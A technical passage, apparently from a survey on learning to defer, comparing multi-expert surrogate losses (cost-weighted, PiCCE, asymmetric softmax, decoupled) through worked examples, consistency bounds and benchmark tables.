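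### Weighting each option by the other's cost

In 2025, Mao and colleagues replaced these weights. For two options, which may be a predictor and one expert, they use a cost-sensitive logistic loss:

L = c_0 · log(1 + exp(s_0 − s_1)) + c_1 · log(1 + exp(s_1 − s_0)),

where s_0 and s_1 are the options' scores. The cost of each option multiplies a penalty for scoring it above the other. If both are right, the loss is zero whatever the scores, so the inputs at x = 10 no longer matter. Scaling up the rule 1 − 2x then drives the loss to zero. Mao and colleagues proved realizable consistency for this loss, as well as a bound that implies Bayes consistency.

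The change also helps when both options are usually right. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and the expert 98%. Under the 2023 loss, the expert's ideal output is 0.98/1.93 ≈ 0.51, and a rule can choose the predictor with an excess surrogate loss of only 0.0002. Under the 2025 loss, the expert's ideal output is 0.05/0.07 ≈ 0.71, and this minimum excess rises to 0.0066. The 2025 loss therefore distinguishes the better option much more clearly, but examples that both options get right no longer contribute to training.

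### Three or more options

For more options, Mao and colleagues give option j the weight

v_j = Σ_{i ≠ j} c_i − (J − 1)

and use the loss L = Σ_j v_j · Ψ(q_j), with a decreasing function such as Ψ(u) = −log u. They count the fixed predictor as one of the experts, so a predictor with two human experts is already a three-expert problem. With plain error, if n of the options are right on an example, the weight is 2 − n for each right option and 1 − n for each wrong one. For three options, this gives:

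| Who is right | Weight of predictor | Weight of expert 1 | Weight of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor and expert 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The theorem on realizable consistency assumes that at most one option is correct on any example. The consistency bound requires non-negative weights, so it needs the same condition when costs are plain errors. Under this condition, the bound for log loss is 2√Δ, which does not depend on J.

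Suppose the scores are 2.0 for the predictor, 1.9 for expert 1 and 1.5 for expert 2, so the outputs are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. If only the predictor is right, the condition is met and the loss is −log 0.40 ≈ 0.92, which training can bring toward zero by raising the predictor's output. If expert 1 is also right, the loss becomes log 0.24 ≈ −1.42. The two right options then have no weight, and the loss falls without limit as expert 2's output approaches zero. Fees can cause the same problem in the single-stage softmax loss.

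Nor does averaging over examples solve the problem. At the running example's input, the expected costs are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so the average weights are −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3. The expected loss is

0.2 · log q_0 + 0.1 · log q_1 + 0.3 · log q_2,

which goes to minus infinity if any output goes to zero, including that of expert 1, the best option. The condition limits the sum of all the accuracies, α_0 included, to 1 at every input. Two options that are each right more than half the time already violate it. Useful experts for a competent predictor will usually do so.

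The member of the family with Ψ(u) = 1 − u does not need the condition. Because the outputs sum to one, its loss equals Σ_j c_j · q_j plus a term that does not depend on the model. The sum is the average cost of picking an option at random with probabilities q_j, and for plain error it is never negative. By the same argument as for the single-stage loss with this Ψ, the deferral loss is at most J + 1 times this average cost, so realizable consistency holds for any number of right options. The 2023 loss with the mean absolute error as its base differs from this one only by a constant, so it has the same guarantee, even for costs based on error. The drawback, as in single-stage training, is weak gradients.

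Mao and colleagues compared the logarithmic version of their 2025 loss with the 2023 log loss. Their three simulated experts were each right on a separate group of classes, comprising 30%, 30% and 40% of the total. The results are averages over five runs:

| Dataset | 2023 loss | 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92% | 93.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.99% | 68.70% |
| SVHN | 96.30% | 96.47% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.81% | 46.62% |

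Exactly one expert is right on every image in this test, so the condition holds. But both losses then give that expert a weight of 1 and the others 0, so each loss becomes an ordinary cross-entropy for predicting the label's group. The new weights therefore cannot explain the gains. The losses still differ in that the 2023 versions fix the score of one option, and training details may also have differed. Mao and colleagues claim only comparable accuracy here and name overlapping expertise as a subject for future work.

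### Regression and mixed tasks

A regression model predicts a number, such as a house price, so it has no class scores to which one could add a score for each expert. A separate deferral rule still works. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, let c_0 be the predictor's squared error, or another bounded regression loss, and c_j the expert's error plus any fee. Such costs can exceed 1, which would make the weights 1 − c_j negative. They therefore weight each option by the total cost of all the others:

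L = Σ_{j=0}^{J} τ_j · ℓ(j),  τ_j = Σ_{i ≠ j} c_i.

These weights are never negative, and the lowest-cost option has the largest weight, so the Bayes rule is unchanged. In the running example, the weights average 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The 2025 classification weights equal these weights minus J − 1. Subtracting J − 1 makes the loss zero on an example with a single right option, but also causes the negative weights.

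Without the subtraction, the options become harder to tell apart as their number grows. Suppose one of 21 options has an expected cost of 0.1 and the rest have 0.3. With log loss and the weights τ_j, the ideal output is 0.0492 for the best option and 0.0475 for each of the others. The 2023 weights give 0.0604 and 0.0470. The published bound for log loss contains the factor √(2J · C), where C is the sum of the largest possible costs. If no cost exceeds 1, the factor is 3.5 for two experts and 29 for twenty. Some of that growth comes from the loss itself, because the weights grow with J while the differences between them stay the same.

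Mao and colleagues also trained predictor and deferral rule jointly with nearly the same formula, subtracting (J − 1) · c_0 so that the predictor's error does not count several times. They compared the two approaches on three small datasets, using linear models for the predictor and deferral rule and neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers as experts. The table shows the mean squared error of the whole system without fees, with the jointly trained system first in each pair:

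| Dataset | Predictor alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 23.4 | 19.0 / 18.6 | 13.2 / 13.3 | 8.5 / 8.8 |
| Housing | 22.7 | 14.9 / 16.3 | 14.8 / 14.8 | 12.4 / 12.0 |
| Concrete | 120.2 | 104.4 / 114.7 | 41.1 / 44.5 | 37.8 / 36.8 |

Including the runs with fees, joint training had the lower error in 14 of 18 comparisons, though many differences were smaller than the variation between data splits. With all three experts available, each approach had the lower error in three of the six comparisons.

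The same weights work when one answer has several parts. In object detection, a model must name an object and locate it, and it makes little sense to split these tasks between experts. Montreuil and colleagues add the classification error, the regression error and the fee into a single total for each option, with adjustable weights on the two errors. They trained a deferral rule over three object detectors, the largest of which needed 23 times as much computation as the smallest. At low fees, the system never used the medium-sized detector, because the largest was more accurate and its fee was only slightly higher. As fees rose, the system shifted cases from the largest detector to the medium-sized one.

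On hospital records, they predicted whether a patient would die and how long the patient would stay. The two simulated experts had different strengths on the two tasks:

| Deferral rule trained on | Mortality accuracy | Error in length of stay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification cost | 71.3% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Regression cost | 50.7% | 1.18 | 38% |
| Combined cost | 70.0% | 1.28 | 66% |

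Adding the mortality error rate to the length-of-stay error gives 1.74, 1.67 and 1.58, so the combined rule is best if both count equally. A hospital that cared mainly about one of the two errors might prefer a different rule.

### Joint or two-stage training

If the classifier can be any function, joint training has no advantage, because the best prediction at each input is the most probable class whether or not the system defers that input. A classifier of limited capacity may be unable to predict the most probable class everywhere, and reducing its errors on some inputs can increase them on others. As Mozannar and Sontag point out, the best classifier for the system may therefore not be the one with the lowest error rate on its own.

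In an extreme case, training the classifier alone can result in a 40% error rate when joint training could reach zero. Suppose 60% of cases belong to class A and 40% to class B, and the expert is right on A and wrong on B. The deferral rule can tell the classes apart, but the classifier must predict the same class for every case. Trained alone, it predicts A. Both it and the expert are then wrong on every B case, so no deferral rule can bring the error rate below 40%. Joint training could find a classifier that always predicts B, with the rule deferring A cases to the expert.

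*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any classes of classifiers and deferral rules, two-stage training loses roughly one over the VC dimension of the classifier class on some distribution with some expert. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. It is usually very large for a deep network, so this guaranteed worst-case loss is tiny. The result does not rule out a larger loss, but the paper also finds that the gap shrinks when the classifier class is much richer than the class of deferral rules.

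The regression results fit this account. A linear predictor has little capacity, so it can gain from concentrating on the cases it will keep. Joint training had its clearest advantage on the Concrete dataset with only one expert. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to first-stage errors carrying over into the second stage. In classification, the jointly trained CIFAR-10 system from 2023 was 0.7 to 1.3 points more accurate than the two-stage one without fees. Both had very small classifiers, but they used different base losses, so this is weak evidence about the effect of joint training.

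Despite its possible gains, joint training can leave the classifier worse than the same network trained alone. It also requires the experts' predictions throughout training. In two-stage training, only the deferral rule needs expert data, so the predictor can learn from every labelled case, and only the rule needs retraining when an expert joins or leaves.

For a large classifier that already fits the task well, two-stage training is therefore the better default, even if retraining is possible. Joint training is worth trying when the classifier is small and the experts are strong on a recognisable part of the inputs. A quick preliminary test is to train a two-stage system, retrain a copy of the classifier on only the cases that the system keeps, and compare the two classifiers on held-out cases that it also keeps. If the copy is no more accurate, specialisation would probably help little.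 Nastaran Okati and colleagues based a full training method on a similar idea in 2021. As Mao and colleagues describe it, the method alternates between training the predictor on cases where its loss is lower than the human's and refitting the deferral rule.

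## Rewarding only one correct expert per example

The softmax loss has a term for every correct expert, so the classes' share of the output, 1/(1 + A), shrinks as the number of experts grows, and the classifier tends to end up worse than the same network trained alone. But a deferral system sends each case to at most one expert, which suggests rewarding only one. Liu and colleagues do this with PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"), which works with either the softmax or the one-vs-all loss.

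### Why the choice must be among correct experts

The obvious version rewards the expert with the highest score if that expert is right. With t for that expert and ℓ for the base loss, it is

L = ℓ(y) + 1{m_t = y} · ℓ(K + t).

This loss is discontinuous, and it can drop when a wrong expert's score overtakes the correct expert's. In the earlier training example, suppose that only expert 1 is right and that expert 2's score rises from 1.5 to just above expert 1's score of 1.9. With log loss, L is 2.50 just before the two scores meet. Once expert 2's score is higher, the second term vanishes and L drops to 1.20.

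Smoothing the jump would not fix this version of the loss, because the second term appears less often when the top expert is less accurate. Putting a worse expert on top therefore lowers the expected loss. In the running example, with η = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and α = (0.7, 0.5), the lowest expected loss is 2.05 with expert 1 on top and 1.85 with the less accurate expert 2 on top.

PiCCE chooses only among the experts who are right on the example. Let j* be the one with the highest score. Then

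L_PiCCE = ℓ(y) + ℓ(K + j*),

and the second term is absent only if every expert is wrong. As Liu and colleagues explain in their conference slides, the indicator 1{m_t = y} can be 0 or 1 when t ranges over all experts, but is always 1 when it ranges over the correct ones. Changing the scores can therefore change which expert gets the reward, but not whether there is a reward. Two correct experts swap places only when their scores are equal, and at that point their terms are equal too. The loss is therefore continuous, provided that ℓ is continuous and treats all experts alike.

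PiCCE's slope still changes abruptly at such ties, and the loss is no longer convex. With log loss, PiCCE is the minimum of several two-term losses, one for each correct expert. Each of these is convex in the scores, but the minimum of several convex functions usually is not, so PiCCE can have local minima that are not global.

### One training step

If both experts are right in the training example, PiCCE picks expert 1, whose score is higher. With log loss, the result is 2.31, the same as the softmax loss when only expert 1 is right. The table gives the movement of each score, before multiplying by the step size, when both experts are right:

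| Option | Softmax | PiCCE with softmax | One-vs-all | PiCCE with one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (true) | +0.005 | +0.337 | +0.119 | +0.119 |
| Class 2 | −0.366 | −0.244 | −0.731 | −0.731 |
| Class 3 | −0.135 | −0.090 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| Expert 1 | +0.100 | +0.400 | +0.130 | +0.130 |
| Expert 2 | +0.396 | −0.402 | +0.182 | −0.818 |

With softmax, the true class regains all the upward push it had lost to expert 2, and expert 2's score now moves down even though that expert is correct. In the one-vs-all version, the training target is "right" for the expert that PiCCE picks and "wrong" for all the others, whatever they actually answered.

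### The chance that at least one expert is right

To average the loss at a fixed input, rank the experts by their current scores. The first expert gets the reward whenever that expert is right, the second only when the second is right and the first is wrong, and so on down the list. Let v_j be the probability that expert j is right and everyone ranked higher is wrong. With log loss, the expected loss is

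−Σ_k η_k · log q_k − Σ_j v_j · log q_{K+j}.

The events behind the v_j never happen together, and they cover every case in which some expert is right. Their sum is therefore

V(x) = P(at least one expert is right | X = x),

whatever the ranking. This replaces the total expert accuracy A in the divisor, and the ideal class outputs become η_k / (1 + V). V cannot exceed 1, so the divisor is never more than 2.

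If the two experts in the running example are right independently of each other, V = 1 − 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.85, and the divisor is 1.85 instead of 2.2. The difference grows with the number of experts. With twenty experts of accuracy 0.7, the softmax divisor is 15, so the output for a class of probability 0.6 is 0.04, compared with at least 0.30 under PiCCE.

Unlike under the softmax loss, the ideal outputs now depend on how often the experts are right on the same example. With accuracies of 0.7 and 0.5, V ranges from 0.7, if expert 2 is right only when expert 1 is, to 1, if the two are never both wrong.

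### The consistency theorem and its condition

Liu and colleagues prove two results about the minimum of the expected loss. The first holds for any experts: the class with the highest classifier output is always the most probable one, because the ranking does not affect the weights η_k. Dividing each softmax class output by the sum of the class outputs gives η_k, while the one-vs-all version gives η_k directly.

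The second result, that the whole system follows the Bayes rule, does need a condition. One expert must be strictly the most accurate at x. Also, adding this expert to any group of the others must raise the chance that at least one member is right by more than adding any other expert from outside the group would. With only two experts, the condition just means that their accuracies differ.

The condition holds, for example, if the experts' answers are independent given the label and the best expert is clearly more accurate than the others on every class. It can also hold if the best expert is more accurate only on the common class. In an example from the paper, one class has probability 0.8, and the best expert is right on it 90% of the time, compared with 60% for two other experts. On the two rare classes, the best expert is right 40% of the time and the other two are right 90% of the time.

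The condition fails in the following case. At a given input, expert A is right on 60% of draws of the label and the experts' answers. Expert C is right on 55%, all within A's 60%, and expert B is right on the other 40%. Starting from C alone, adding A raises the chance that someone is right from 55% to 60%, while adding B raises it to 95%. PiCCE still gets this case right, because at its global minimum the weights are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. Liu and colleagues point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they expect the guarantee to extend further.

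However, it does not extend to every pool. One counterexample adds to the running example a third expert who is right exactly when expert 2 is wrong. Expert 1 is still the best, with an accuracy of 0.7 against 0.5 for each of the others. Ranking expert 1 first gives the three experts weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. Ranking expert 1 last gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5, because one of experts 2 and 3 is always right. Log loss is lower when fewer experts share the weight, so the second ranking has the lower expected loss, 2.98 against 3.10. The outputs are then 0.30 for class 1, 0.25 each for experts 2 and 3, and zero for expert 1. The system answers class 1 and has an expected deferral loss of 0.4, although deferring to expert 1 would give 0.3. The one-vs-all version fails in the same way.

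This case could easily arise with a generalist and two specialists with complementary skills. It shows that PiCCE is not Bayes-consistent for all distributions, unlike the ordinary softmax and one-vs-all losses. Minimizing either of those losses would lead to choosing expert 1 here.

### Reading the best expert's accuracy from the outputs

The preprint's formula for the best expert's ideal softmax output, α · V/(1 + V), where α is that expert's accuracy, appears to be a misprint. An earlier lemma gives V/(1 + V) as the output of all the experts together and 1/(1 + V) as that of the classes. The formula derived in the appendix proof is α/(1 + V), the only version consistent with the theorem's conclusion. In the two-expert running example, the printed formula gives expert 1 an output of 0.322 instead of the correct 0.378. Because 0.322 is just below class 1's output of 0.324, the system would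 not defer.

We therefore recover the accuracy by dividing the expert's output by the sum of the class outputs, as with the ordinary softmax loss. This gives 0.378/0.541 = 0.70, whereas the printed formula would give 0.82.

The conversion works only for the top expert. For expert 2 it gives 0.15, the probability that expert 2 is right when expert 1 is wrong, rather than expert 2's accuracy of 0.5. The outputs therefore don't show whether expert 2 is worth asking when expert 1 is unavailable. Applications that need every expert's accuracy require a different loss.

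### Results beside the standard losses

Liu and colleagues compared each standard loss with its PiCCE version, averaging over three runs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, each simulated expert was 94% accurate on two classes of living things, 75% accurate on the other living things, and guessed on the rest. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, each was 88% accurate on five dog breeds, 75% accurate on other breeds, and guessed on everything else. MiceBone consists of microscope images of collagen fibres, which eight human annotators labelled. Chaoyang consists of colon tissue images with labels from pathologists. The table shows the system's error rate in per cent:

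| Dataset and experts | Softmax | PiCCE with softmax | One-vs-all | PiCCE with one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 18.48 | 18.32 | 19.46 | 19.10 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | 21.13 | 18.11 | 22.91 | 18.63 |
| ImageNet, 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 | 45.77 | 42.41 |
| ImageNet, 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 | 66.56 | 42.25 |
| MiceBone, 2 | 15.17 | 15.23 | 14.91 | 14.06 |
| MiceBone, 8 | 16.72 | 13.35 | 16.72 | 13.03 |
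| Chaoyang, 2 | 1.32 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| Chaoyang, 8 | 3.35 | 2.04 | 2.48 | 1.02 |

With small pools of experts, PiCCE mostly makes little difference, and on MiceBone with two experts it is slightly worse than the plain softmax loss. With the largest pools it is better in every comparison, by as much as 24 points for one-vs-all on ImageNet. The accuracy of the classifier inside the system stays roughly level with PiCCE as experts are added, but falls under both standard losses. PiCCE also increases coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself. On MiceBone with eight experts, coverage was 44% with the softmax loss and 61% with its PiCCE version.

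A likely reason for PiCCE's gains over one-vs-all is that it changes what the shared hidden layers have to learn. Under PiCCE, most experts have the target "wrong" on most examples, which is easy to fit and so probably interferes less with the classifier. The smaller divisor cannot explain the gains, because the ideal one-vs-all class outputs are η_k for any number of experts.

MiceBone is the best evidence, since all eight annotators are real people and PiCCE's error falls as more of them are added. On Chaoyang, only two of the experts are real pathologists, with accuracies of 87% and 91%, and the rest are simulated copies of them. System errors of 1% to 3% are also surprisingly low given those accuracies. To reach them, the system would have to predict very well which cases each pathologist gets wrong.

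On CIFAR-100, going from 4 to 20 specialists lowers the error of the softmax version of PiCCE by only 0.2 points, although the 16 added specialists are strong on 32 more classes. PiCCE prevents the harm that extra experts do under the standard losses, but it gains little from the added specialists here. This may partly be because a specialist helps only if the system can identify from the image which one to defer to. Another possibility is that training settles on a few experts early and then neglects the others.

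### Correct experts who are not picked

Montreuil and colleagues raised this second possibility as an objection to PiCCE in April 2026. They agree that PiCCE solves the problem it was designed for, because an example has at most two log terms and its gradient no longer grows with the number of correct experts. But if expert i is right and PiCCE picks another expert, the derivative of the loss with respect to expert i's score is 2q_{K+i}, which is always positive. Gradient descent therefore lowers that score, as it did for expert 2 in the training step above. When several experts are right, PiCCE rewards only the one with the highest score, so a small initial lead can grow. The weights v_j also change whenever the ranking does, which Montreuil and colleagues describe as a moving target.

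Lowering a correct expert's score is not in itself a mistake. It is how PiCCE keeps the divisor below 2, and in the running example expert 2 should end up with a low output. The harm comes when the weaker expert gets ahead. The table shows the ideal outputs for each ranking of the two independent experts:

| | Expert 1 ranked first | Expert 2 ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Output of class 1 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
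| Output of class 2 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Output of class 3 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Output of expert 1 | 0.378 | 0.189 |
| Output of expert 2 | 0.081 | 0.270 |
| Expected surrogate loss | 2.570 | 2.750 |
| Decision | Ask expert 1 | Answer class 1 |
| Expected deferral loss | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Both columns are local minima. The weights are fixed and the loss is convex as long as the ranking stays the same, and the outputs in each column agree with the ranking that produced them. In the second column, expert 1 gets credit only when expert 2 is wrong, which is 35% of the time. Expert 1's score therefore understates its 70% accuracy, and the system wrongly keeps the case.

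With two experts, ranking the weaker one first is a local minimum whenever the difference between their accuracies is smaller than the probability that both are right. Here the difference is 0.2 and the probability is 0.35, so the condition holds. Good experts are often right on the same cases, so this local minimum will be common. It does not exist if the two experts are never right together.

It is harder to say how often training gets stuck in this local minimum. To get from the second column to the first, the scores have to pass through a tie, where the expected loss is at least 2.763. That is only 0.013 above the local minimum, so random variation between training batches might be enough to carry the scores across. The neglected expert also still gets credit when the leader is wrong, so training does not ignore it completely, although Montreuil and colleagues suggest that this can happen.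 But a network shares its weights across inputs, so an expert who leads on most inputs may start ahead even where a specialist is better. When Montreuil and colleagues tested a case like this with a linear model and two experts, training never chose the specialist.

That test satisfied the condition of the consistency theorem, but its result does not contradict the theorem, which describes only the global minimum. Montreuil and colleagues object that consistency does not describe how gradients act on the way to that minimum. This matters less for the ordinary softmax loss, because with fully flexible scores every local minimum is also global. It matters much more for PiCCE, where training can get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. More data would not remove this local minimum, since both minima belong to the expected loss.

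The objection does not affect the result about the classifier. The class outputs are the same in both columns, so a system that ranks the wrong expert highest can still have a sound classifier. Low classifier error is therefore not evidence that PiCCE has ranked the experts correctly.

A plausible remedy is to train with the ordinary softmax loss first and then switch to PiCCE. The softmax loss ranks the experts by accuracy, and ranking the most accurate expert first is always a local minimum of PiCCE, even in the three-expert example where the global minimum is wrong. This would work only to the extent that the first stage ranks the experts correctly, and specialists who are useful on few inputs are the hardest to rank.

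## Separate outputs for classes and experts

PiCCE limits how much of the softmax output can shift from the classes to the experts, but the class and expert outputs together still sum to one. Two other losses use a softmax over the classes alone and a separate probability for each expert. Their outputs have the same form as the true η(x) and α(x).

### The asymmetric softmax

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, attribute the softmax loss's impossible accuracy estimates to its symmetry. A multiclass loss is symmetric if renumbering the options only renumbers their scores. Such a loss treats deferral as one more class, so with one expert, deferral's share of the output can exceed its ideal limit of 1/2. Cao and colleagues prove that every accuracy estimate from such a loss is either unbounded or a modified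 version of an unbounded one, such as an estimate capped at 1. Capping helps little, because it changes an estimate of 4 to 1, which would mean that the expert is certain to be right.

Softmax is therefore not the cause. An ordinary one-vs-all loss has the same fault if it serves as the base loss ℓ in the general formula, whereas the version of Verma and Nalisnick avoids it by treating deferral differently from the classes. The asymmetric softmax does so too. Its outputs are

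p_k = exp(g_k) / Σ_i exp(g_i),  t_j = exp(d_j) / (exp(d_j) + B),

where B is the sum of exp(g_k) over all classes except the one with the highest score. The loss is

L = −log p_y − Σ_j [ 1{m_j = y} · log t_j + 1{m_j ≠ y} · log(1 − t_j) ].

Leaving the top class out of B keeps the scores comparable. If that class has score g, its output is exp(g) / (exp(g) + B), the same formula as for an expert, so the option with the highest score has the highest output. In the running example, the exponentials of the class scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives B = 0.4. The exponentials of the expert scores are then 0.93 for the expert with accuracy 0.7 and 0.40 for the one with accuracy 0.5. Expert 1 has the highest score, as the Bayes rule requires.

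The expected loss is a cross-entropy for the classes plus one two-class problem per expert, so its minimum is at p_k = η_k and t_j = α_j. (The appendix formula for several experts has a sign error that would reward low estimates for correct experts. The formula above is the corrected one that Montreuil and colleagues use.)

Cao and colleagues also prove that, with one expert, the excess deferral loss is at most √(2Δ), where Δ is the excess surrogate loss. The same bound applies to the classifier's own excess error over all inputs, including deferred ones. Montreuil and colleagues list this surrogate loss as having no explicit constant, but Cao and colleagues' proof extends to any number of experts J with the same constant, √2.

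The 2023 experiments all used a single expert. In the CIFAR-100 rows below, the expert was right 94% or 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. ImageNet-16H consists of distorted photographs with human labels. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs, and the softmax accuracies are capped at 1 before computing the ECE:

| Task | Error: softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric | ECE: softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric |
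|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% | 18.7 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% | 24.1 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| ImageNet-16H | 15.1 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 22.9 | 11.6 | 8.1 |
| Hate speech | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The gains in accuracy are mostly small, but the classifiers differ more. In the first row, coverage was 40% with softmax, 70% with one-vs-all and 85% with the asymmetric softmax. When Cao and colleagues let the system defer at most 10% of cases, the classifier had to answer many that it would otherwise have deferred, and the error rose to 59% with softmax but only to 23% with the asymmetric softmax. On the chest X-rays, the asymmetric softmax had lower coverage than one-vs-all, 14% against 19%, although Cao and colleagues describe its coverage as always significantly higher than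 that of the other losses.

### How expert errors reach the class scores

The quantity B appears in every expert's estimate and depends on the class scores. An error in an expert's estimate therefore changes the class scores during training. For any class k other than the top one, the derivative of the loss is

p_k − 1{k = y} − π_k · Σ_j (t_j − 1{m_j = y}),  π_k = exp(g_k) / B.

The first two terms are those of ordinary cross-entropy. Montreuil and colleagues call the last one leakage. For the usual training example, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0 for the classes and 1.9 and 1.5 for the experts, gradient descent moves the scores as follows:

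| Option | Output | Neither expert right | Only expert 1 right | Both experts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (true) | 0.665 | +0.335 | +0.335 | +0.335 |
| Class 2 | 0.245 | +0.625 | −0.106 | −0.837 |
| Class 3 | 0.090 | +0.230 | −0.039 | −0.308 |
| Expert 1 | 0.643 | −0.643 | +0.357 | +0.357 |
| Expert 2 | 0.547 | −0.547 | −0.547 | +0.453 |

When both experts are wrong, the scores of the two wrong classes rise, and class 2's score rises faster than the true class's. Raising these scores increases B, which lowers the experts' stated accuracies.

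The leakage averages zero at the minimum, but it can still be large on single examples. If 20 experts are each right 70% of the time and the model already estimates this exactly, the sum in the leakage term has a standard deviation of 2.0 when the experts are right independently of each other. The worst case for this loss is redundant experts, who are always right together and raise the standard deviation to 9.2. By comparison, the ordinary part of the derivative never exceeds 1.

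### The decoupled loss

Montreuil and colleagues remove B. They keep the softmax for the classes and give each expert an ordinary sigmoid, t_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−d_j)). The decoupled loss is

L_dec = −log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [ 1{m_j = y} · log t_j + 1{m_j ≠ y} · log(1 − t_j) ].

This loss is cross-entropy plus the expert terms of the one-vs-all loss, each weighted by λ/J. The derivatives are p_k − 1{k = y} for class k and (λ/J) · (t_j − 1{m_j = y}) for expert j. In the training example, the class scores now move by +0.335, −0.245 and −0.090 regardless of the experts' answers. With λ/J = 1/2, expert 1's score moves by +0.065 if that expert is right and by −0.435 otherwise, and expert 2's answer has no effect on it. The gradient on the class scores therefore does not grow with the number of correct experts, as it does under the softmax loss, and the loss does not lower the scores of correct experts,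 as PiCCE can.

The system answers with the most probable class if max_k p_k ≥ max_j t_j, and otherwise asks the expert with the largest t_j. The comparison must use the probabilities, because adding a constant to all the class scores does not change any p_k. In the training example, class 1 has the highest score, 2.0, but its probability is 0.665 and expert 1's is 0.870, so the system defers. Code that takes the highest of all K + J scores, as the other losses allow, would incorrectly choose class 1.

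Estimating every expert's accuracy also allows fees to change without retraining. If expert j charges a fee b_j in addition to the loss for an error, the system can compare max_k p_k with t_j − b_j.

The drawback of separate outputs is that the classifier's part of the loss ignores the experts, so the classifier cannot specialise in the cases it will keep. In the earlier linear example, minimising the decoupled loss gives the same 40% error rate as minimising the softmax loss. If the two parts share no layers, minimising the decoupled loss amounts to training a classifier and J models of expert correctness separately, and λ has no effect on the result. Any improvement over that older method must therefore come from shared layers.

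### Testing the claim about the constant

The theorem of Montreuil and colleagues says that

excess deferral loss ≤ max{2√2, √(2J/λ)} · √Δ.

At one input, the excess surrogate loss Δ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted class probabilities, plus λ/J times the sum of the same divergence for each expert. This divergence is the extra log loss from using the wrong probabilities. As in the one-vs-all proof, the extra error is at most twice the largest error in any output. Pinsker's inequality bounds that largest error by √(2Δ) for a class and √(JΔ/(2λ)) for an expert, and doubling these gives the two parts of the constant. The bound then extends to the average over inputs as before.

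Tracking the errors of the two competing options separately improves the constant to max{√2, √(J/λ)}.

Montreuil and colleagues present this as the first multi-expert guarantee with a constant that does not grow with the pool, provided that λ/J stays fixed. That is correct as a statement about the constant in their theorem. But fixing λ/J means raising λ in proportion to J, and Δ then adds up the errors of more experts at full weight. Suppose that the class probabilities are exact and every expert's stated accuracy is off by 0.05, which adds about 0.005 per expert to the divergence when accuracies are near one half:

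| | J = 8, λ = 4 | J = 32, λ = 16 | J = 32, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per expert, λ/J | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Constant | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| Excess surrogate loss Δ | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Bound on excess deferral loss | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The bound grows with J whether or not the constant stays fixed, and in this example it grows more when the constant is fixed. The true excess deferral loss is at most 0.10 in all three columns, because no output is off by more than 0.05. The bound depends on J because the proof replaces the largest expert error with the combined error of all the experts.

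The constant also doesn't distinguish this loss from the alternatives. The derivations in earlier sections give constants of 2 for the softmax loss and 1 for one-vs-all, neither of which depends on J. At λ/J = 1, the asymmetric softmax and the decoupled loss have the same excess surrogate loss for the same stated probabilities, and therefore the same bound. They differ in how training behaves, which only experiments can measure.

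### Benchmarks

The following results need an independent check because Montreuil and colleagues ran all the tests themselves, including those of the competing losses. On CIFAR-10, they also chose λ/J on validation data but report no comparable tuning for the other losses.

The CIFAR-10 experts are simulated and redundant. The best is right on 70% of images, each further one is right one percentage point less often, and whenever a weaker expert is right, all the stronger ones are too. CIFAR-10H adds human labels to the CIFAR-10 test images. Covertype is a table of forest plots with seven types of tree cover, and its five experts are models trained on different features or regions. The table shows system accuracy in per cent:

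| Loss | CIFAR-10, 8 experts | CIFAR-10, 32 | CIFAR-10H, 5 | CIFAR-10H, 20 | Covertype, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Classifier alone | 91.0 | 90.8 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 | 88.0 | 95.9 | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| PiCCE with softmax | 85.8 | 85.9 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.8 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 78.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 89.9 |
| Softmax | 81.5 | 71.2 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 89.9 |
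| 2025 single-stage loss | 70.3 | 70.3 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 87.7 |

The accuracy of the classifier inside each system, again in per cent, was:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 8 experts | CIFAR-10, 32 | CIFAR-10H, 5 | CIFAR-10H, 20 | Covertype, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 90.9 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 94.1 |
| One-vs-all | 87.5 | 84.4 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| PiCCE with softmax | 88.8 | 88.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 91.1 |
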